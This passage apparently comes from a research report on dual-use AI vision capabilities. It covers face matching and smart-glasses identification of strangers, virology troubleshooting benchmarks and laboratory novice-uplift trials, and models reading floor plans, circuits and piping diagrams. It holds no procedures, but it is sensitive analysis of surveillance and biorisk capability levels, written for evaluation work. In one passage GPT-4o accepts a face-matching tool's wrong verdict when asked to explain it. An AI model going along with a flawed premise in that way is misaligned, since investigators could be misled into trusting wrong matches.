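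A model can have a low equal error rate and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. Qwen3-VL-8B had the same equal error rate (2.9%) on a second near-infrared collection, with 725 people, as on the first, but its true-match rate at 1% false matches fell from 85.7% to 35.1%. On the first collection, showing the model one matching and one non-matching pair before the test lowered its true-match rate from 85.7% to 72.0%.

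### Using both kinds of model together

A general model could still be useful for supplementing a specialist. Sony and colleagues tested this by combining specialists' similarity scores with those of BLIP2, an open-weight vision-language model. On IJB-C, at a false-match rate of one in a million, the specialist AdaFace found 73.2% of true matches alone and 85.8% with BLIP2. ArcFace, another specialist, gained much less, rising from 83.1% to 85.9%. Switching from AdaFace to ArcFace, without BLIP2, would therefore have given most of the improvement.

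General image models and specialist face-recognition models use different parts of the picture. Sony and colleagues widened the crop to include the ears, hair, shoulders and background. At a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000, the general model OpenCLIP then identified 81.7% of true matches, up from 65.0%, while the specialist model AdaFace fell from 99.1% to 77.3%. AdaFace's users can avoid that drop by cropping to the face. The general model's reliance on hair and surroundings is a weakness if the aim is to recognise someone months later in another place.

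Sony and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and xAI's Grok-4 the 4,000 pairs that AdaFace found hardest in a third collection. AdaFace got 42.0% right, Grok-4 58.6% and GPT-4o 74.5%. AdaFace's low result was almost inevitable, because its own scores determined which pairs went into the test. Grok-4 recognised 91.3% of the same-person pairs but also accepted 74.1% of the different-person pairs as matches. GPT-4o declined to score 221 pairs, and the paper reports its accuracy as 74.5% with those counted as errors and 78.8% with them left out. On a broader set of about 24,500 pairs, adding either chatbot's score to AdaFace's did not improve the results.

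The wording of the question can matter more than the model's ability to compare faces. In a smaller test, Sony and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether two photos showed the same person, and it judged all 200 pairs correctly. When they told it AdaFace's verdict and asked it to explain that verdict, it got only 116 right. It accepted AdaFace's error in 84 of the 100 pairs that AdaFace had misjudged. An investigator who asks a chatbot to explain why software matched a suspect is therefore likely to get a convincing explanation even when the match is wrong.

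### Recognising someone by body and clothing

Person re-identification means recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, often without a clear view of the face. Qin and colleagues report that general models are already good enough at this to be used without a specialist model. They tested models on 1,500 pairs of pictures from Market1501, a standard collection, with half the pairs showing the same pedestrian and half showing different ones. InternVL-Chat-v1.2-Plus, an open-weight model, was right 88.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for an early specialist model.

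To decide whether that was good enough, they calculated how much of the specialist's lead over random answers the model had achieved:

$$\frac{88.73 - 49.47}{95.26 - 49.47} = 0.86$$

The same model also scored 0.86 on ordinary pairs of faces, where its error rate was 7.4% and the specialist's was 0.5%. That is a lenient score for a model that makes about fifteen times as many errors. Such leniency may be reasonable for Qin and colleagues' purpose, which was to find out whether a chatbot needs outside help to answer users' questions about pictures, but tracking someone through a city is much more demanding.

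The pair format doesn't resemble a search of many cameras. Researchers normally use Market1501 to test how well a system ranks a gallery, but Qin and colleagues replaced the ranking with pairs to make scoring easier. If the general model's mistakes were split evenly between false matches and misses, it would wrongly match about 1,130 of 10,000 other people recorded by the cameras. Under the same assumption, the early specialist would wrongly match about 470, which is also far too many, but it can rank the candidates so that a person only has to check the first few. The pair test doesn't measure how well the general model would rank them.

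*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a real search. Its ten tasks use 20,710 query and gallery images, and include finding a person from a sketch or a written description. In its tests, general models were effective overall but weak on thermal and infrared images. *Multimodal LLM-Empowered Re-Ranking for Generalizable Person Re-Identification* (2026) uses the general model only to reorder search results. This makes sense because the general model is slow, and this way it has to process only a shortlist.

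Body matching depends less on vision than face matching does. Qin and colleagues hinted to the models that clothing is the main evidence when faces are blurry and postures differ. A guard can describe clothing in words, such as "red rucksack, white trainers, grey hood", and a text-only model could compare such descriptions. Nobody can describe an ordinary face precisely enough to pick it out of a million. Testing models on the same pairs with captions and then with images would show how much the images add. Clothing stops helping once the person changes clothes, so matching by clothing is more useful for following someone through a station than for finding them a month later.

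### Three routes to a name

None of these tests requires the model to name anyone. A chatbot can name a person by matching the face with a labelled photo, recognising a famous face from its training data, or using other information in the picture, such as a badge or caption.

*FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) includes 300 multiple-choice questions that test whether models can identify celebrities. Qwen2-VL-72B, an open-weight model, got 68.7% right. GPT-4o got 28.0%, slightly below the 29.0% expected from random choice. Refusals probably explain GPT-4o's low score. Narayan and colleagues report that it declined many questions in other parts of the test, and they counted any response without a usable answer as wrong. Poor face perception can't be the explanation, because GPT-4o did slightly better than Qwen at comparing high-resolution faces (78.0% against 76.3%). If GPT-4o had refused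 every celebrity question, it would have scored close to zero, so it apparently answered some of them, but the score doesn't show how many celebrities it could identify without refusals.

Memory can also raise scores on matching tests. The CFP photos show celebrities, so a model that recognises an actor in both pictures can answer "yes" without comparing the faces closely. This would not work for most stalking victims, because training data contains few or no photos of them with their names attached. To match a private person, a chatbot needs a gallery or search tool to supply the other photo.

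Rules against naming people from their faces mainly hide which faces a model remembers. They do less to hide how well it matches faces across photos, at least in the test by Sony and colleagues, where GPT-4o gave an answer for about 94% of the hard pairs. They also may not stop a model from identifying someone by a name badge, which requires no face recognition. A tester could separate these three ways of identifying people by running the same photos with the face blurred, then with all text and background removed, and then with a labelled photo of the same person alongside. As a small precaution of this kind, Sony and colleagues randomised the file names so that they could not reveal the answer.

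### From I-XRAY to NameTag

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system that combined Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses with a face search engine and a language model. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, it could automatically use a stranger's face to find their name, phone number and home address. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* reports that it could also find occupations, details of family members and partial Social Security numbers.

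I-XRAY is poor evidence that general models can identify strangers by sight, because the face matching came from PimEyes, a specialist service that searches for faces online. The language model helped turn the search results into a profile. A patient person could have done that by hand, so the main uplift was probably in speed and convenience. Other cameras would also have worked, as Engadget points out, though the glasses make it easier to photograph people without their noticing. The students did not run a controlled test, so their demonstration doesn't show how often the system misidentifies people. PimEyes warned of "irreversible consequences" and banned the students' accounts, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have ‘irreversible consequences’*.

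Two years later, in June 2026, WIRED found code for a face-recognition system called NameTag in Meta AI, Meta's own app for the glasses. *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) reports that Meta had added core components as early as January. The feature did not appear to be switched on, and Meta said it was only exploring the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the software was on 50 million phones and that Meta removed the code one day after WIRED's story.

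SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026), a blog post that draws on WIRED's reporting, describes NameTag as comparing each face with profiles stored on the wearer's phone. It could have named only people who already had a profile there, while I-XRAY used PimEyes, which can find strangers whose photos are online.

A small gallery also reduces mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. If the phone held 1,000 profiles and the wearer passed 500 other people in a day, the system would make 500,000 comparisons. At a false-match rate of one in a million, the glasses would give a stranger the wrong name about once every two days. At Qwen2-VL-7B's equal error rate of 8.54%, there would be about 43,000 wrong matches a day. Those people might not know they had been filmed, because some owners disable the recording light, as Horne notes.

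## Laboratory images and the virology troubleshooting test

Judging a laboratory image usually takes training. An experienced biologist can see that cells in a dish are dying, while a beginner with the same written instructions may carry on for days without noticing. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists judging the health of cells by eye among the skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. A model that could make such judgements from a phone photo would provide part of that training.

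This matters for biological weapons because novices need more than written instructions to make them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that one of the main bottlenecks for novices is learning laboratory skills, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that is hard to put into words). Several developers test models for these skills with the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio.

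### How the test works

The version used for most published scores has 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists who have a PhD or are working towards one. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so the questions cover methods that have legitimate uses but could also be misused.

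This scoring makes lucky guesses rare. Six statements allow 64 combinations of true and false, so random guessing would succeed less than 2% of the time. The scoring also makes good models look weaker than they are. If a model judges each of six statements correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole question right only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. If one of those statements depends on the picture and the model has to guess at it, the figure falls by almost half, to 0.9⁵ × 0.5 = 30%.

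Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the test, even though they answered questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The average is low partly because the scoring is strict, and partly because the experts couldn't ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, as a virologist with a real problem could.

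### The rise in scores

Anthropic treats a score at or above the expert average as notable, while OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Recent models pass both thresholds easily. Anthropic reported 57.4% for Mythos Preview, compared with 48.3% for Opus 4.6. The table adds results from Anthropic's system cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had updated its test software to support newer models' reasoning settings.

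| Claude model | Original software | Updated software |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | – |
| Mythos Preview | 57.4% | – |
| Opus 4.7 | 50% | – |
| Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

Opus 5 scores three points higher than Mythos 5 with the original software and four points lower with the updated software. Differences this small are therefore weak evidence that one model is better, and Anthropic does not treat them as meaningful. A score of 57% on 322 questions also has a margin of error of about five points. The nine-point rise from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is better evidence of a real improvement.

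OpenAI's models have reached a similar level. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than every expert who had taken the test. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 55.8%, or 63.1% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. The difference implies that the model refused about 7.3% of the questions. If it had done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored about 60%.

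### How much of the score comes from seeing?

Many VCT questions do not require an image, although developers call the test multimodal and Anthropic describes it as a test of virology questions "that include images". According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions (62%) in a newer version of the test, from July 2026, require an image. Reflection tested its first open-weight model on only the other 107.

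On these text-only questions, Beam scored 52% and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 open-weight models, scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts. Models can therefore far outperform virologists at this kind of troubleshooting without using vision. Reflection rightly warns that its results do not apply to the full multimodal test.

They do show how little the expert threshold reveals about sight. Suppose GLM-5.2 took all 279 questions and got every image question wrong. Its correct answers to the text questions alone would give it

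$$\frac{0.564 \times 107}{279} = 21.6\%,$$

almost exactly the expert average of 22.1% on the older version. A few correct guesses on the image questions would take it past the experts. A model with no vision could thus reach the level that Anthropic considers notable on a "multimodal" test.

A score of 57% is harder to reach without answering image questions. Assuming the same mix of questions, even a model that got all 107 text questions right would also need to get about 30% of the image questions right. But it could answer some of those from the wording alone, without using the picture. The invented scores below show how two very different models could get the same total.

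| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 107 text-only questions | 80% | 45% |
| 172 image questions, with images | 43% | 65% |
| 172 image questions, images removed | 40% | 20% |
| Whole test, with images | 57% | 57% |

Model A knows a lot of virology and gains only three points from the images, while Model B gains 45. Someone who can describe a problem in technical language would do better with A, but a beginner who can only send a photo and ask what went wrong might do better with B. Reporting scores for text and image questions separately would show part of this difference, but measuring how much the images help also requires testing the models with the images removed (image ablation). A finer breakdown could separate charts, whose values a user could type out, from photos of cells, which a beginner would struggle to describe.

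SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 comes closest to such a breakdown. It charts scores on the text-only questions separately from those on the full test, but does not give a separate score for the image questions. No one seems to have published a run of the VCT with the images removed, although any developer with access to the questions could easily do one.

Scores on SecureBio's text-only tests give weak evidence about whether images make the VCT harder. GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on a text-only test about human pathogens, 12.7 points more than on the full VCT. Beam scored 61% on the same pathogen test, nine points more than on the text-only part of the VCT, so most of GPT-5.5's gap could come from harder questions rather than images. Results on a text-only molecular biology test leave more room for an effect of images. GPT-5.5 scored 4.2 points higher on that test than on the full VCT, while Beam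 scored 3.5 points lower on it than on the text-only VCT questions. The two models have different strengths and took different releases of the VCT, so these comparisons can't replace a proper ablation.

### Other tests of laboratory images

Asadi and colleagues ran a microscopy test with and without its images, and GPT-5.1 scored 17.5 points lower without them. The test does not focus on dual-use virology, but it is more informative on this point because it shows that images can matter even when a model answers many questions without them.

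LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse, includes FigQA, which tests how well models interpret figures. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider LAB-Bench less informative about biological risk than the VCT, partly because it builds on published information and was not designed to measure risky skills. Published figures are also easier to read than most laboratory photos, because scientists choose a clear example, label it and add a scale. A beginner's photo may be blurred or miss the part of the dish that matters.

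In a test closer to research practice, SecureBio's experts gave GPT-5.5 two figures from an unpublished study. It interpreted both correctly, and more completely than GPT-5.4 did. The model could not have memorised these figures, but two successes are weak evidence of how often it would succeed. It had also just proposed experiments for the same research question, so it already had clues to the figures' likely subject.

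Other troubleshooting tests remove the visual step. For ProtocolQA Open-Ended, OpenAI gives the model a published procedure with an error added, describes the result in words and asks how to fix the procedure. The question writer has already identified what went wrong with the result, which beginners often can't do. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on the 108 questions, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. Both scores are below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra's lead over experts on the VCT therefore does not extend to every form of troubleshooting, even when the result is already described.

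### From answers to laboratory work

Besides a correct answer, a successful experiment requires equipment, materials and manual skill, and the user has to notice that something is wrong before asking about it. Ho and Berg point out that existing tests barely cover access to laboratories or the physical skills that people learn by doing. In the VCT, an expert has already chosen a useful image and written down the relevant background. A novice may send the wrong photo, leave out the mistake that caused the problem, or fail to recognise a bad answer.

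Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use models to answer such questions. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy worked on the written tests, alternating between the internet alone and the internet plus several leading models. On the VCT, they scored 5.1% without the models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. This uplift ratio of 5.4 applies only to answering questions on a screen. Because the 27.7% is a single score for the whole test, it can't show whether the models' vision helped.

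The study covered eight sets of tasks, and a separate group of 47 people with technical backgrounds did some of them. Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as 4.16 times greater accuracy, but that figure is an odds ratio. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models.

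An Anthropic trial with Mythos Preview also involved no laboratory work, so the participants had no results to photograph. Biologists with PhDs, but no background in biological weapons, had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure. Graders checked each procedure for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make it fail. The 12 participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten using Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete procedure.

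### A laboratory trial in which novices could send photos

Hong and colleagues ran the largest trial in a real laboratory, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked without human guidance on five tasks that model producing a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

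The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

For all three core tasks, the uplift ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no benefit on its main measure, but the models could still have more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

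Other results suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial and estimated that AI models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The model group also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. It did worst relative to the internet group in assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that better vision would not have fixed.

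Participants could show the models what they saw, since they had smartphones and their training before the trial covered the models' vision tools. But 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. The number of images a person uploaded did not predict success at growing cells (odds ratio 0.95, 95% confidence interval 0.59 to 1.52).

That is weak evidence that the images were useless, because participants chose when to send them. Those whose cells were dying would have had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. The models were also from mid-2025. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Watching someone do the work may teach visual judgement better than getting written comments on a photo, and people could watch such videos before chatbots accepted images.

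Growing cells is the task in which looking closely should matter most, and the model group had its clearest lead there. But that lead could have come from the models' written instructions, which participants obtained easily for this task. Testing this would require a third group whose models accept only text. If images alone raised success by as much as the whole difference in the table, from 55.3% to 68.8%, a trial would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with the roughly 77 per group that Hong and colleagues had.

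### Are the tests saturated?

Critics argue that developers no longer learn much from automated biology tests. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public ones, although the VCT was then an exception. They considered low scores reassuring but found high scores hard to interpret, because multiple-choice questions leave out much of the real work. They still thought that beating experts on the VCT made it more plausible that models could help amateurs, because the test is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge.

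Scores of 55–59% on the VCT leave plenty of room for improvement, so the test is not saturated in that sense. But every model in the table of Claude scores is far above the expert average, so that threshold no longer distinguishes between them. A higher threshold would help distinguish between models, but it would not measure how much a beginner gains in the laboratory.

Developers partly accept the criticism. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra passed its thresholds on three of four tests of laboratory skills, but said that two of these three may be saturated and that it might retire them. As a precaution, it still treats the model as able to give novices meaningful help, though it says further laboratory trials could change that conclusion. Anthropic dropped the biological tests that its earlier Opus 4.5 had saturated but kept the VCT, which it uses alongside trials with people and exercises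 in which experts probe the model and rate how much it helps. It is also supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skills.

The developers' caution is reasonable, because the trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a substantial benefit and the models have improved since. But repeating the same test on each new model will not show how much the models help novices. Publishing separate scores for the image questions, with and without the images, would at least show whether the models are getting better at the visual judgement that novices lack.

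## Reading technical diagrams

Circuit diagrams, floor plans and piping diagrams are easier to describe in words than a photo of dying cells, so a model's vision matters most to someone who has only the drawing and can't read it. In published tests, general-purpose models read the labels on technical drawings well but often get the connections between parts wrong.

### What reading a diagram requires

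To read a piping diagram, a person has to recognise the symbols for pumps and valves, follow the lines between them, read the tags and pipe sizes, and work out what the equipment does. Mechanical drawings add another difficulty because they show a part from several sides. *MechVQA* (Kou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reader must match features across these views and know the drafting standards. *Blueprint2CAD* (2026) tests this matching by asking whether a drawing and a computer-generated picture show the same part. The two usually have different viewpoints, so comparing outlines is not enough.

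A model that can read technical diagrams could help an attacker study a building, a manufacturer copy a controlled design, or a saboteur understand an industrial plant. In one recorded misuse case, operators collected floor plans of religious sites.

These harms require different levels of accuracy. A rough reading may show which room is which or what a plant produces, but one wrong connection may make a copied circuit fail. Reading the drawing is rarely the main obstacle. Most adults can read a simple floor plan, and someone able to make a part from a drawing can probably read the drawing too. A model would help most with a kind of drawing the user never learned to read. The tests below score models working alone, so they do not measure how much a model helps a user.

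### Floor plans and engineering drawings

*AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on counting features in 120 floor plans. The table shows how often three of the models got the exact number.

| Model | Doors | Windows | Bedrooms | Toilets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39% | 34% | 89% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28% | 27% | 91% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 16% | 91% | 76% |

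Gemini 3 Pro had the highest published average, 51%. Its four scores in the table average 61%, so the published average probably includes a fifth score, for counting all enclosed rooms, which was also part of the prompt. There is no human score for comparison.

Floor plans often label bedrooms and toilets in words but show doors and windows only as symbols. Kondratenko and colleagues suggest that the models relied on the labels. Rerunning the test with the labels blanked out would show whether they did.

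Exact counts are a strict measure, and Gemini's door counts were off by only 15% on average. The study also included 192 questions about 21 drawings. The top models' accuracy was up to 95% on questions about reading text, and between 60% and the high 70s on questions about where things are. Someone studying a building would care more about its layout than the number of doors, so the counting scores alone understate how useful the models could be.

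Larger drawings are harder for models. *LED-BENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 377 questions about 107 complete mechanical, architectural and transport drawings. An answer counted as correct only if every essential detail was right. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 52.7%, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, scored 24.8%. This test has no human score either.

In a sample of errors, only 12% came from misreading a label, number or symbol. Another 17% came from attaching a detail to the wrong object, and 47% came from misreading how objects relate, such as which parts connect or in what order. The rest were mistakes in combining the evidence or calculating the answer.

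Some of the relationship errors probably also came from lost detail. The architectural drawings had a median length of about 6,800 pixels. GPT-6 Astra's "high" setting would shrink a sheet of that length and ordinary paper proportions to about 1,900 pixels, and lettering 20 pixels tall to less than six. When Li and colleagues gave four models four overlapping close-ups along with the whole sheet, average accuracy rose from 36.4% to 49.3%. The close-ups removed about a fifth of the errors, more than the share attributed to misreading. Anyone can crop a drawing before uploading it, so tests on whole sheets may understate what a user who does so could get from the same model.

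Letting the models choose where to look was less reliable. When they first selected up to two regions to reread, their average accuracy on mechanical drawings fell from 44.1% to 36.5%.

Scores for identifying parts can also mislead. *Enginuity* (Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues, 2026) uses drawings from ten public US military repair manuals. On 494 drawings, four models found 61–87% of the numbered parts, and Claude Opus 4.7 did best. But this score only measures whether a model lists the right item numbers, so a model could do well by counting up from 1 without recognising any parts. The models' descriptions overlapped with the manuals' by only 3–18% after a penalty for missed parts, though this is partly due to differences in wording.

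Reading charts is a different task because it mostly involves recovering values and trends, but recent scores suggest that models are quickly improving at reading graphics. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page reports scores without tools on Chartography, a chart-reading test, of 73.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, 72.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 71.0% for GPT-6 Astra. The previous version of Fable, 5.1, scored 44.8%. None of the three leading models appears in the floor-plan or engineering-drawing results above, so those results may already understate what the best models can do.

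### Circuits and specialist software

Circuit schematics show most clearly the difference between recognising parts and following connections. In *Circuit-MLLM*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) drew on a collection of 12,000 schematics to test general models and one they had trained for the task. GPT-5.1 identified a component's type 96.5% of the time, but correctly listed everything connected to a component only 30.2% of the time. Scores on the connection task are multiples of 0.1 points, which suggests that it had about 1,000 questions.

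The open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B was the best general model at listing connections, scoring 42.9%. The specialized model, built on the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 57.3%. Both kinds of model did worse on more complex circuits. GPT-4o's lists were fully correct for 62.6% of easy circuits and 13.4% of hard ones, while the specialized model's were fully correct for 76.4% and 28.5%. Deng and colleagues report no human score.

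Other studies found similar errors. *AMSbench* (2025) found that models could often follow local connections and explain what a circuit did but failed to produce a complete netlist, a text list of components and their connections. In *TopoAgent* (2026), missed connections made up 56% of the errors on network diagrams. A model can therefore describe a system's purpose correctly while leaving out part of its structure.

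The specialized circuit model had an advantage over the general ones because it was trained on 5,000 questions made in the same way as the test questions, though from different images. Ordinary further training on these questions produced most of its improvement on the connection tasks, raising the average score of the underlying 7B model from 45.1 to 67.7. The full method, which included a new design, raised it to 72.3. Safety tests that cover only general models as released may therefore miss what someone could achieve by training an open-weight model on drawings.

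Kou and colleagues found a similar result with mechanical drawings. They collected 3,281 drawings and 20,778 questions, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on part of the set. It beat the best closed model by 7.57 percentage points on the rest. Some of the reference answers come from a majority vote among AI models, so a mistake that many models share could count as correct.

SINA (Aldowaish, Karumanchi and colleagues, 2026) is software that digitises circuit drawings. It uses a neural network to find components and conventional image processing to trace wires, then uses GPT-4o to assign labels and write the netlist. On 40 schematics it scored 96.67%, compared with 35.5% for Masala-CHAI, an earlier tool. Each score is the product of separate scores for text, components and structure, not the percentage of circuits read correctly. SINA got all the connections right in 37 of the 40 circuits.

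Aldowaish and colleagues left schematics with crossing wires, a common difficulty, out of the test because Masala-CHAI can't process them. In a separate test, SINA detected 87% of crossings.

The researchers who tested SINA did not run GPT-4o or any other general model alone on the 40 schematics. Deng and colleagues compared Masala-CHAI with general models, but they ran it with a small 7B model. In that setup, Masala-CHAI listed all the connections correctly for 19.1% of questions, behind GPT-5.1. The two studies used different drawings and measures, so their results can't be combined to rank SINA against GPT-5.1. Commercial floor-plan software is also hard to judge because, as Kondratenko and colleagues note, its makers rarely publish results from transparent, standardised tests. There seems to be no fair comparison between the leading general models of late 2026 and the best digitisation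 software.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a drawing has 60 connections and a model reads each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a fully correct reading is

$$0.98^{60} \approx 0.30,$$

or about 30%. At 99.9% accuracy per connection, it rises to 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. A small improvement in reading single connections can therefore turn a model that usually makes a mistake somewhere into one that rarely does.

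In practice, errors cluster. A model that misunderstands one symbol may misread it everywhere but make no mistakes on drawings without it. This makes fully correct readings more common than they would be if errors were independent, as the calculation assumes.

It also makes asking the model again less useful. If the errors in three readings were independent, a majority vote would raise accuracy per connection from 98% to about 99.9%. But the same model is likely to repeat many of its mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

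How much harm one mistake does depends on the user's purpose. Of SINA's 40 netlists, 39 ran in a circuit simulator without an error message, but only 36 behaved like the original circuit. In one of the others, the software had connected everything correctly but swapped the labels of two resistors. A netlist that seems to work could therefore mislead someone copying a design, though the swap might not affect someone who only wants to know what the circuit is for.

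### When the information also exists in words

Models often answer questions about a diagram's connections more accurately from text than from the drawing. *When Can Text Replace Vision?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B on 720 questions about 240 flowcharts. The model got 27–29% right from the images and 87% right from a text version of the data behind each chart.

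Part of that gap exists because the images did not show some of the labels needed to answer the questions. On the 124 questions about one such label, the model got none right from the image and 123 right from the text. Without those questions, the scores would be about 33–35% from images and 85% from text, which is still a large gap.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model transcribe each flowchart into text and then answer from its own transcription. It got only 23% right. Compared with answering from the supplied text, it scored 39 points lower on the smallest charts and 85 points lower on charts with 21–40 boxes. But on computer-generated program flowcharts and logic circuits, it did nearly perfectly from both the image and its own transcription, after retrying transcriptions that were incomplete or malformed. The difficulty evidently depends on the kind of diagram and question.

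The gap is smaller for piping diagrams. In *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams*, Alimin and Schweidtmann (2026) asked several models from 2025 19 questions about one diagram. The answers averaged 0.66 out of 1 when the models were given the image and 0.84 when they were given a text description of its connections. Wrong answers on the right topic earned partial credit, so 0.66 probably overstates how often the models were correct. In *Beyond Pixels* (2026), giving six models a list of connections extracted by software raised their average accuracy at finding faults in electrical schematics from 12% to 47%.

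If the connections are already public as text, the drawing adds little danger for questions of this kind. For example, the repair manuals that Kumar and colleagues used pair each assembly drawing with a table naming its parts.

Even incomplete text from a diagram can reveal a lot about how its parts connect. *From P&ID Drawings to Process Graphs* (Zhu, Duong and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on piping diagrams of two plants. In one approach, the model worked from the drawing. In the other, one copy of the model listed the equipment tags it saw, and a second copy inferred the connections from that list without seeing the drawing. The table shows the average share of connections each approach got right over ten runs.

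| What the model used to infer the connections | Plant with 53 connections | Plant with 101 connections |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 56% | 59% |
| Drawing and process description | 60% | 67% |
| Equipment tags without design rules | 50% | 38% |
| Equipment tags, process description and general design rules | 81% | 74% |

A model given the tags and general engineering knowledge thus recovered more connections than one that saw the whole drawing. An equipment list could reveal much of a plant's structure even if the owner kept the drawing secret. But both drawings used consistent tags, and the design rules gave their usual meanings. The equipment list of an old plant with irregular names might reveal much less. Zhu and colleagues did not give the design rules to the model that saw the drawing, so a model with both might do best. Two drawings are too few to show how general the result is, and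 there is no human score for comparison.

A drawing can still help a model when the text is complete. *NEMESIS2.0* (2026) reports a test on seven circuits, with and without the schematic, with ten runs for each. From the netlist alone, the model identified the type of circuit 20–80% of the time, depending on the circuit. Adding the schematic removed all the errors. Engineers tend to draw familiar circuits in familiar arrangements, which may make the type easier to recognise from a picture than from a list. Seven circuits are weak evidence of how often a drawing adds something to a complete netlist.

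Vision may add the most danger when the information is only in a drawing, such as a scanned plan of an old plant. A text-only model can't help until someone transcribes the drawing, and an untrained person might need an expert to do that. A vision-language model could remove that need, but how much it helps depends on the errors described above, which an untrained person is the least likely to notice.

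### Safety tests

A search of papers from 2025 onwards on the preprint server arXiv found no safety tests of how well models read blueprints or schematics. The search did not cover news reports, other websites or developers' system cards, so such a test may exist elsewhere. In 2023, red-teamers, experts who probe a model for dangerous behaviour, commented on examples of GPT-4V reading scientific diagrams, but their comments do not give a success rate.

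The closest work tests whether models recognise unsafe requests that include images. In *EviSafe* (2026), for example, a model decides whether to answer, add a warning or refuse, and states where the risk comes from. The sources it can choose from include the user's text, words in the image, objects, the scene, and combinations of text and image, but none refers specifically to the connections or dimensions in a drawing. Like other refusal tests, *EviSafe* doesn't measure how well a model can read a floor plan.

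Testers could measure the hazard without sensitive material by using public drawings of harmless systems. They could give one group of untrained people a drawing and a model, a second group the drawing and digitisation software, and a third the drawing alone. A fourth group could get a model and only the equipment list, since Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that some of the models' apparent skill at reading drawings may come from the equipment names.

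## Video, overhead images and recorded misuse

Street cameras and drones record continuously, so someone using them to follow a person or find a vehicle has to pick out a few moments or small objects from a great deal of footage. For this work, developers have long trained specialist detectors, which are neural networks that mark certain kinds of object in an image. A general model can also describe a scene and answer questions about it, but it usually marks objects less accurately than a detector trained on similar images.

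### Surveillance video

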